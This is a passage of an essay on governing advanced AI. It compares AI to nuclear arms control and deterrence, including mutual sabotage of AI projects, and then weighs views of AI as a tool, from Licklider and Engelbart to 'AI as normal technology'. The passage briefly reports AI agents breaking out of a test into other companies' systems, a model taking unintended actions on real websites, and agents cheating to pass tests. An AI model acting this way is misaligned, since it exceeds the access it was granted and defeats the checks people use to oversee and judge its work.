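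Her main finding is that the analogy can be useful even if AI and nuclear weapons are not much alike. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing a contest between rivals. Past failures, and AI's differences from nuclear weapons, show which policies would not work. The radical plans of the 1940s also make equally radical plans for AI easier to discuss.

She is right about concepts and imagination, since neither involves a prediction. A warning does depend on how alike the two cases are, because a plan that failed in 1946 counts against a similar plan today only if the cause of the failure is still present. Her selection also favours the analogy, because people who think the comparison is worthless seldom write detailed studies of nuclear treaties.

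### International ownership

In March 1946 a group of advisers to the US government, led by David Lilienthal and including Oppenheimer, proposed in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report that no country should own the means of making an atomic bomb. They doubted that inspection alone would work, because the same uranium and many of the same plants serve both power stations and weapons, and inspectors would have to guess what each government intended to do with them.

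The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant, leaving countries with only the safer work. Any national uranium mine an inspector found would then be a violation, whatever its owners said it was for. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would still have some on theirs.

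The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added punishments for violators and said no country could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss control afterwards. In July, while the talks continued, the United States exploded two more atomic bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll. A UN commission endorsed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

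Hatz reports several explanations, including growing hostility between the two powers, reluctance to give up sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. A 2025 study she reviews, by Boudreaux and colleagues, emphasizes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. Baruch's timetable would have required Stalin to open his territory and stop his own programme while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what Stalin was doing. Perhaps no timetable would have worked, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

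Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the idea of international control for new technologies in 2024. In an AI version, an international body might own the largest data centres and have the sole right to train the most powerful models. As with international control of nuclear technology, inspectors would have a simpler job, because they would need to establish only that somebody else was carrying out a huge training run, not why.

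An AI agreement would also face the problem of timing. The leading country would have to hand over its best systems, and its engineers would still know how to build them if the agreement collapsed. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not regard a plan as fair if it locks in one nation's lead. Chinese critics made a similar objection to Dario Amodei's call for chip controls. Private companies' ownership of most data centres adds an obstacle that Baruch did not face.

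### Inspection in return for peaceful use

President Dwight Eisenhower took a less ambitious approach in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, offering other countries help with civilian nuclear technology. The speech led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, they could have civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognized nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

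Much of the inspectors' work is bookkeeping. A country declares how much nuclear material it has, and the agency measures, seals and films it to check that none is missing. For plutonium, the agency aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb. This works only for material the agency knows about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. The agency later gained wider powers of access, but it still cannot enforce the rules itself and must refer violations to the UN Security Council.

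In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed a similar agency for superintelligence, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, backed the idea of one for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists three common criticisms of such proposals: that countries broadly agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA itself has failed. It rejects the last because most assessments judge the agency remarkably successful. That seems fair, with exceptions such as North Korea, which left the NPT and built a bomb. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and there are now nine.

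Lack of political will is a bigger obstacle. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) finds "no appetite for anything remotely as elaborate" and notes that the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, does not mention an agency. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the technology's spread would be hard to control. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the agency that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, are more optimistic. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases.

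Under the 1968 NPT, which some people want to copy for superintelligence, the superpowers kept their weapons, and most of the countries that promised not to build any had little prospect of doing so soon. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only after the two superpowers could destroy each other and both saw an advantage in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The treaty is therefore a good model for stopping superintelligence from spreading beyond the United States and China, but a poor one for stopping those two countries from building it, which is what people who fear losing control of superintelligence most want.

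### Chips in place of uranium

Advanced AI requires huge numbers of specialized chips, much as nuclear bombs require highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce. Governments might therefore control AI by controlling chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends treating advanced chips much as governments treat enriched uranium. Officials would license sales, track the chips and try to stop smuggling.

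Part of this comparison is strong. Very few companies can make the chips. One Dutch firm, ASML, supplies the machines that print the most advanced ones, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures most of them. A data centre large enough to train a leading model is also hard to hide, because it uses as much electricity as a city and gives off a lot of heat. But the concentration that makes control possible also creates a risk, because much of the industry is in Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

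Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who developed the case for controlling computing power, acknowledge two limits to the nuclear comparison. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and people can release a trained model's weights. The second limit makes inventories less useful for detecting theft. A careful count would reveal that 8 kilograms of plutonium had been stolen, but it would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the owner would still have the weights and all the chips.

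Dangerous uses of chips are also harder to tell from ordinary ones, because the same chips can train a dangerous model one month and answer customers' questions the next. As methods improve, developers need fewer chips to reach a given ability, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a simple bomb changes much less. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the threshold for inspection, and each reduction would subject more ordinary businesses to it.

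Arms controllers have at least once found a way to distinguish a banned weapon from a similar permitted one. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the longer-range SS-25, whose first stage looked much the same from outside. The two sides agreed that American inspectors could live beside the factory at Votkinsk and X-ray large containers leaving it. An AI treaty would need an equivalent method for showing what a data centre was doing without exposing company secrets.

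Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws on more than 50 years of nuclear verification under more than a dozen agreements. Baker thinks the difficulties of verifying AI treaties could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled successfully, if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. That is plausible for large training runs, but it does not address stolen models.

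### Mutual assured destruction

Strategists usually credit deterrence, not inspection, with keeping the superpowers from attacking each other. By the 1960s each side had enough missiles, many of them on submarines, to destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Strategists call this ability a second-strike capability and the resulting standoff mutual assured destruction (MAD).

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the logic in one equation. Suppose a surprise attack costs I to mount and has a probability π of disarming the enemy. Success brings a prize worth V, while failure brings retaliation that costs the attacker D. The attacker breaks even when

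πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0

so the prize must be worth at least

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With invented values of 10 for I and 1,000 for D, an attack with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile if the prize exceeds about 120. The threshold rises to 1,020 at a 50% chance and 19,200 at 5%. In this model, submarines keep the peace by making π, the chance of success, small. Missile defences can raise it, since they might stop the few missiles that survive a first strike. That was one reason the superpowers agreed to limit their defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

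The same paper argues that waiting, which lets a country survive a nuclear standoff, would not protect it in a race to AGI. The paper assumes that the winner would dominate the loser in every domain, so the loser could not retaliate. If the winner lost control of its system, the country that had held back would be ruined as well.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think threats could still prevent such a race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They reason that a country with the only superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals, or might lose control of what it had built. Either outcome would endanger the rivals, so they would sabotage the project before it was complete. If every government expects sabotage,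 none should attempt such a project. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

The sabotage could escalate from spying to secretly spoiling a training run, then to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and threats against other targets. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments make these steps known in advance so that a rival can back down early. It also suggests building data centres far from cities and limiting their defences so that sabotage remains possible, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles.

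*Superintelligence Strategy* uses this reasoning to argue against the crash programme that Leopold Aschenbrenner and a congressional commission favour. Such a programme would succeed only if China did nothing while the United States built a decisive weapon. General Groves could hide whole towns from Germany and Japan, but a data centre of the necessary size would be visible from space, and China could attack it or its suppliers. This objection does not depend on MAIM being a good policy, only on China being frightened enough to act. An American government that doubts China would be that frightened must explain why.

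MAD and MAIM have similar names but quite different requirements.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What each side must see | An attack, or its results | A rival's approach to superintelligence |
| What each side must threaten | To destroy the attacker's country | To stop the rival's project |
| What must survive | Its own weapons, after being attacked | Its ability to reach and damage the rival's project |

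### What each side can see

Progress towards superintelligence is harder to recognise than a nuclear explosion. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a government counting chips and data centres could miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had cost much less than its American competitors. Officials could also make the opposite mistake and attack a country that was buying chips for an ordinary cloud service.

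Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real emergencies were rare. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that a country's spies would detect this 90% of the time but would also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years when no rival was close. An alarm would then be correct only about 16% of the time.

Nuclear warning systems also produce false alarms. In September 1983 a Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a mistake. A country with a secure second strike can wait to find out whether an alarm is real, because it can still retaliate if it is. Under MAIM, a country that waits may lose its only chance to act, so errors in intelligence are more dangerous than under MAD.

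The trigger for an attack is also unclear. Hendrycks has suggested "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. David Abecassis replies in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this trigger leaves almost no margin for error, and that companies will approach the threshold gradually, with no step that clearly crosses it. He also argues that the plan is circular, because countries are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

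Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They add that deterrence does not require a precise line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The example is weaker than it looks because few governments have any ordinary reason to black out the United States, whereas AI companies have strong commercial reasons to automate their research, so they will keep moving towards the line.

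### What each side can threaten

Sabotage might only delay an AI project. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to an earlier copy if someone damages the latest version. Abecassis cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games he has taken part in or studied, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects, and both projects slow down but continue.

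A more damaging attack could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to some cyberattacks. Chinese leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war, and if American leaders expected this, the threat of Chinese sabotage would not deter them.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, three analysts at the RAND Corporation, argued that the threat of sabotage alone gives a government little reason to stop its AI project. The government loses the project whether it stops or a rival destroys the work, so it risks little more by continuing, and it might succeed. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten something besides the project, which makes a wider war more likely.

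Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even against a government determined to continue. It would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions. These are real benefits, but slowing and watching a race is much less than the word "assured" implies.

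### What must stay vulnerable

MAIM fails if a country can protect its AI project from attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is sympathetic to the proposal, raises the concern that projects could become too secure for spies and hackers to damage. Missiles would then be the only threat, and a crisis could go straight from protest to bombing. Governments would therefore have to deliberately leave some of their most valuable computers vulnerable, even though companies would have strong reasons to protect the same computers from criminals.

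Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND critics, draws the opposite conclusion. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and that each disperse and harden its systems so that an attack would achieve little. He thinks MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also look to the Cold War for ways to make the AI industry more resilient.

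The two sides disagree mostly about how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small advances, spread unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would give one country complete control. In that case, threatening to bomb data centres adds danger for no good reason. But if a few months of automated research could produce an overwhelming lead, rivals would have no way to stop a well-protected project. Nuclear history cannot settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on how quickly AI can improve itself.

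Some writers also doubt that even a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney think that countries could probably protect enough of their nuclear weapons to retaliate, and that a rival might steal the superintelligent model. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites the analyst Edward Geist, who expects AI to be good at deception, which would make hidden missiles harder to find. If ordinary nuclear deterrence would still hold, MAIM is less necessary.

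### Sabotage as a precedent

Critics of MAIM often compare it with MAD point by point, which Hendrycks and Khoja consider unfair because the comparison was meant as a teaching aid. MAIM works by stopping a project in advance, like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, so it needs neither a second strike nor proof of who carried out an attack. They also want it to last only for some years, until countries can verify one another's promises. In their view, the danger of mistaken attacks comes from the race itself and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

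The reply answers some of the criticism, but it also gives up the best evidence for MAIM. If MAIM does not work like MAD, decades without nuclear war do not show that it would keep the peace. The relevant evidence comes from attempts to stop a rival's nuclear programme by force, and it is mixed. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria did not rebuild it.

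Those attackers were also much stronger than their targets. The United States did not bomb the Soviet programme in the years before 1949, when it alone had atomic weapons. Kennedy's officials considered action against China's programme, but China tested a bomb in 1964 without interference. Great powers have so far accepted nuclear-armed rivals rather than go to war to prevent them. A defender of MAIM can answer that superintelligence would threaten them more than a few bombs did, but leaders would have to be sure of that before any superintelligence existed.

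### Does agreement need a Hiroshima?

AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, so several of the scholars in Hatz's review doubt that countries will agree to control it. They argue that the city's destruction in 1945 convinced governments that the danger of nuclear weapons was real. They have a point about official attention, since Zaidi and Dafoe, also in the review, describe the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when officials took seriously plans that would normally have looked naive.

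Judging by the dates, however, a catastrophe was not enough to produce agreement. The Baruch Plan failed the year after Hiroshima. The IAEA was founded 12 years after the bombing, the NPT was signed 23 years after it, and the first limits on the superpowers' own missiles came four years after the NPT. Some people also saw the problem before the bombing. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to consider international control in 1944. Countries also agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of Antarctica in 1959 and out of orbit in 1967, before anyone had put them there. Those bans were easier because no government had to give up a weapon it relied on.

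Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Waiting would be especially risky with superintelligence because people might not get a chance to negotiate after losing control of it. They could negotiate after Hiroshima because the bomb had destroyed one city and its makers still controlled the weapon.

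Smaller accidents might be warning enough, and some happened in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into other companies' systems, many people called for a pause. World leaders at the UN called for restraint in September. In *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's response, Aguirre (2026) asked for practical solutions as well. Anna August, who audits AI systems, doubts in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026) that a pause will come, because no company or country can risk stopping first. August proposes that developers register powerful models before release, report accidents by a legal deadline and let independent auditors into their test environments.

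The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a better precedent for this than Hiroshima. It ended without a nuclear explosion, yet within a year the superpowers had set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. These agreements did not require either side to give up warheads, just as August's proposals would not require any company to slow down.

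## AI as a tool for human thought

People who compare AI to a bomb or a golem usually want to know how to contain it. Others compare it to writing, libraries or electric motors, which people use for their own purposes. They want AI to help people understand and do more, and many of them think superintelligence is the wrong thing to aim for or fear. This tradition is older than the home computer, and one of its founders did not expect computers to remain helpers forever.

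### Licklider's partner and Engelbart's clerk

In the spring and summer of 1957, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider tracked how he spent his working hours. He found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. Once he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise, but no two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He spent several hours making the figures comparable, then learned what he needed in a few seconds. He was also embarrassed to notice that he often chose problems based on how much clerical work they involved. He had studied only himself and hoped he was not typical.

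Licklider proposed a remedy in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. Computers would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data, plot the graphs and look things up. He wanted computers to do this while a person was still thinking about the problem. At the time, a commander who wanted a computer's help in a battle would have formulated the problem one day, spent the next with a programmer, and waited another week for the computer to run a 47-second calculation.

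Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can survive without the other. He distinguished human-computer symbiosis from the use of an ordinary tool, where the human operator "supplied the initiative, the direction, the integration, and the criterion", and from automation that leaves people only the jobs engineers could not mechanize.

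Licklider's 85% figure implies a limit on how much the partnership can speed up work. If a computer did all the clerical work instantly, the other 15% would still take as long as before, so the whole job would go about 6.7 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.15). Any further speedup would require the machine to take over some of the goals and judgements. Licklider expected this eventually, conceding "dominance in the distant future" to machines alone and writing that people would supply the goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much military problem-solving by themselves before 1980. Licklider thought that might leave 15 years to use symbiosis, though he added that the 15 could be 10 or 500. His argument is therefore hard to use in support of partnership as a permanent alternative to superintelligence, because he saw partnership as a stage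 on the way.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, was more interested in improving the person. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he wrote that people extend their natural abilities with physical objects, language, training and methods of working. He wanted to improve all four together. A computer alone would do little for someone who had not learned new ways of working with it.

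Douglas Engelbart imagined an architect working at a screen three feet across with a computer he called a "clerk". The architect sketches an excavation, adds walls and moves the whole building five feet, and the clerk redraws the scene after each change. When the architect checks the windows, the clerk calculates that one of them will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect makes the design decisions, and another architect could later load the same file and follow the reasoning behind them.

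Engelbart recommended starting with the quickest gains and using the added ability to pursue the next ones, and he wanted to improve computer programming first. AI companies now similarly use AI that writes code to help build better AI. Each round makes the model more capable, but it may or may not do the same for the model's users, whereas Engelbart's plan was to make people more capable each time.

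The Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* says that researchers and the market took a very different path from Engelbart's and fell far short of his vision. In a related criticism, *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that chatbots give users an illusion of control and that people who rely on them too much lose skills. It recommends more non-conversational systems and AI built as modular infrastructure. Such a system might resemble the one used by Engelbart's architect, who inspects and changes a drawing instead of accepting a finished answer.

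### The Soviet preference for tools

In January 1950, *Time* magazine put a Harvard computer on its cover and asked, "Can Man Build a Superman?" Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015) recounts that Boris Agapov, science editor of the Soviet *Literary Gazette*, replied in May with a scornful article. Over the next decade or so, Soviet scientists and philosophers came to agree that computers were "tools to think with", not "thinking machines".

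Matthijs Maas, in his survey for the Institute for Law & AI, reports that the preference held back AI as a field, so that the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognize the label until 1987. The preference also shifted researchers' attention to "situational management", the control of large and complex systems. The United States, by contrast, spent $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on a military programme to build "machines that think".

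Kirtchik's *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*, which draws on the Academy's archives, gives a more complicated history. The Academy set up its first council on AI in 1973, and the field gained a council separate from cybernetics in 1987. Party ideologues did not impose the tool view by themselves, since many enthusiasts for cybernetics shared it. These enthusiasts argued that calculation is not creative. They also argued that human thinking is social, the product of generations of people working together, so a machine that imitates one person's reasoning misses most of it.

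The engineer Anatoly Dneprov turned the argument into a short story in 1961. In it, 1,400 young mathematicians in a stadium pass ones and zeros to one another according to fixed rules. After several hours, the organizer tells them that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Because none of them knew they were translating, he concludes that a computer that translates does not think either. But no single brain cell understands Portuguese, and people who speak it do, so the parts' lack of understanding does not show that the whole lacks it.

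The Soviet programme concentrated on managing things such as oil fields and, in its more ambitious plans, the national economy. Its members wanted programs that dealt with situations as people do. Kaissa, a Soviet program, became world computer chess champion, but they did not count it as AI because it won by searching through moves. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, whose work on statistical learning later made them famous, also remained outside the programme. Today's models draw far more on statistical learning than on situational management. The view of computers as tools helped keep Vapnik and Chervonenkis's research out of the official field but did not stop it.

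It is hard to say how much a metaphor held the Soviet Union back. In 1986 about 250 Soviet specialists worked on AI, compared with probably several thousand in the United States. Germogen Pospelov, the former air force general who led the campaign for the field, linked its weakness to the country's growing lag in computers and software. A shortage of good computers would have hurt Soviet AI whatever people called it. The case also shows that a "tool for thought" need not serve ordinary people, since these tools were often meant to help central planners.

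### Libraries and mirrors

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, makes an argument related to the Soviet one that intelligence is social. It argues that a large model is less like a mind than like writing, print or a library. Those inventions let people use what others have learned, and a model does this by summarizing and rearranging an enormous record of human work. The paper also compares models with markets and bureaucracies, which reduce what millions of people know to a price or a statistic.

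On this view, AI may change society as much as print did, mainly by changing who can find, copy and profit from knowledge. Farrell and his co-authors want social scientists to help study those effects now rather than wait for a machine mind to arrive. One question is what happens to the variety of human culture when many people get their summaries from a few models.

The library comparison explains well where a model's knowledge of history or French comes from. It is weaker for abilities that a model learns through reinforcement learning, which uses trial and reward instead of written records. A library also does not write new books by itself or log in to a website to test an idea. The people who built the library are still essential to an AI system, but it can now produce things that none of them wrote.

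Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, prefers to call AI a mirror. A model can reproduce recorded human thought, including its prejudices, without feeling or understanding anything, just as a mirror can show a face without containing a person. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she writes that an AI tool is "dark inside". At a conference in 2023, she asked the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio how a machine without empathy or moral intelligence could become "superhuman" just by solving problems faster.

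She expects such language to make people value their own judgement less. She agrees with Bengio that governments need to control unreliable AI in weapons and critical infrastructure, but thinks they can do so without calling it superhuman. Maas warns in a survey that the mirror comparison may suggest that a model's biases come from society and not from the technology, which is convenient for the company that chose the data.

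Vallor is right that solving problems is only part of being human, but superintelligence requires only that part. A system with no inner life could meet the definition, and it could still cause harm by running a power grid badly. Her argument gives little reason to think that superintelligence is impossible, though it is a reason to avoid the word "superhuman" when talking about a person's worth.

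### Electricity and the slow factory

Factory owners began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but the large gains in productivity came only 30 or 40 years later. Erik Brynjolfsson takes this finding from the economic historian Paul David and discusses it with Paul Krugman in *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*. A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Many owners simply replaced the engine with a big motor. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. The IMF (2025) cites the historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that the gains from steam also came late in Britain, only after 1830.

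The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they call AI a tool that people can and should control. By "normal" they mean that a better model changes society only after a long series of steps. Somebody has to turn the model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and firms and laws have to adapt. Each step can happen only so fast, so they expect the whole process to take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean minor.

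Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate the gap between trying AI and depending on it. By one early estimate, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. He recalls that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, although Narayanan knows of no skill at which radiologists beat AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. He thinks most future work will consist of telling AI what to do and keeping it under control.

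Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to concentrate on resilience, society's ability to withstand shocks from any source. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, as the chip controls modelled on those for uranium would. In their view, such restrictions concentrate power and make the shock worse when the technology eventually spreads. They would instead fund training, open data and energy.

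In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they also repeat a testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The claim about persuasion already looks doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is not quite acting against one's interests, so the result does not strictly refute the prediction, but AI did outperform trained people by a large margin.

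*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This seems right. Factories were slow to benefit from electricity because people had to redesign them, and an electric motor could not help with that. An AI system can help redesign an office, write the software and train the staff. It cannot yet pour concrete or pass a law, so how much the delays shrink will depend on which of these tasks a change requires.

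Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about delays also does not show that superintelligence is impossible. They wrote in 2025 that the concept, as usually understood, was incoherent, and that self-improving AI would not produce superintelligence because better design cannot remove outside obstacles. Clinical trials may take years however clever the drug's designer is, but having to wait for them does not make the designer less intelligent. Such obstacles would limit what a superintelligence could do, at least for a time, and a person may reasonably care more about that than about its intelligence.

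By November 2026 the two had changed their emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for "dramatic institutional change" and say they take AI's automation of AI research seriously. They criticize both people who think superintelligence will remove all obstacles and people who defend every existing institution against it. If drug trials are the bottleneck, they want to ask whether simulations or better regulation could speed them up. The electricity comparison is more useful in this form because it helps people find the particular delay and decide whether to keep it.

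### Is superintelligence itself a myth?

Some critics think the whole debate about superintelligence rests on a story. James O'Sullivan of University College Cork made this argument in Noema (December 2025). He treats superintelligence as a political idea that lets a few companies claim money and authority for a future they present as inevitable, while drawing attention away from the harm AI already does. The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) similarly describes the promise of AGI as part of the companies' pitch to investors. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has been marketing since the 1955 grant proposal that introduced it, and that it groups unrelated technologies together and borrows its appeal from science fiction.

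Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026) that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that making language models larger will not be nearly enough. The article appeared on 10 September 2026, the day after Anthropic employees publicly warned that AI could kill billions of people. Newport dismisses the idea that models will improve themselves as something futurists have repeated since the 1960s. He expects "cyber mayhem" instead of extinction, and blames it on companies that take reckless risks because they believe they are racing towards the most powerful technology ever.

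O'Sullivan's and Bender's charge is about the purpose the idea serves, so no achievement by a machine could refute it. A company can profit even from a prediction that comes true. Newport's claim is easier to test, and it turned out to be a poor judgement of language models. He had pointed to game-playing programs, protein research and self-driving cars as impressive AI that owes little to language models. Ten weeks later Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, unsolved since 1859, that its language model Claude had found with a mathematician's guidance.

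That is still far from being better than people at nearly everything. Kapoor and his co-authors had agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. They see a growing gap between tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as a formal proof, and tasks where it can't. In the autumn of 2026 nobody had built a superintelligence, but AI had passed the best people at some tasks once seen as signs of genius. Calling superintelligence a "fairy tale" is wrong when part of it has arrived, though it is fair to doubt that the rest must follow.

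Newport's account of the harm has held up better. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, and that the impact was minimal. These incidents are closer to mayhem than to extinction. But some of them happened during ordinary use inside the company, which weakens his view that trouble comes mainly from reckless experiments with an otherwise safe technology.

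### Agents and the choice to build them

The main objection to all these comparisons is that AI agents pursue goals, while a library, a mirror and a motor do not. Agents do so at least in the practical sense that they keep choosing new steps until they finish a task, and they now work for hours or days. By Licklider's definition of a tool, the human operator supplies the initiative, the direction, the integration and the criterion. Someone who gives an agent a day's work supplies the goal and judges the result, but the agent takes most of the initiative in between. An agent that cheats to pass a test in effect replaces the person's criterion with another.

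The change is clearest in AI research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The company relied on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work, so the exact figure calls for some caution. It is also a poor measure of speed. If that 26% had taken no time and the rest had gone on as before, the research would have been only about 1.35 times as fast, though in practice AI also helps with the work that people lead. Even if the true share were half the reported one, it would be hard to describe AI's role as that of a clerk preparing graphs.

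Defenders of the tool view reply that autonomy is a design choice. Engineers can build a system that suggests a step and waits for approval, or one that carries on alone. They decide whether it can reach the internet, spend money or change its own code. Newport makes this argument about OpenAI's agents, which broke into other companies' systems. In his account, OpenAI had already added dangerous features and removed restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor think many of the limits on an AI system should lie outside it, where improving the system cannot remove them. In his encyclical, Pope Leo wants technical progress to remain an instrument, which also depends on people having this choice.

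The reply is correct about any single system, but the rejoinder is that competition determines the choice. Suppose two laboratories start with work like Licklider's. One keeps its staff in charge of the 15% that involves goals and judgement, so it can work at most 6.7 times as fast as before. The other leaves its staff only 3% and can work up to 33 times as fast. If speed wins customers and investors, the first laboratory will be under pressure to hand over more of the work, even if everyone there would prefer a partnership.

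The advantage is smaller if the agents do the work badly, since work that somebody has to redo saves no time. Competition can even favour supervision where mistakes are expensive. Customers and the law also restrain firms in many fields. Hospitals do not let software replace doctors just because a rival hospital might. Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century.

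Those restraints are weakest inside an AI company. When it uses a new model for its own research, it needs no licence, has no customer to convince and already employs people who know how to use it. The delays that factories faced in adopting electricity hardly apply, although experiments still take time and computing power. The comparison with electricity therefore works least well inside AI companies, which is also where people who fear superintelligence expect it to appear.

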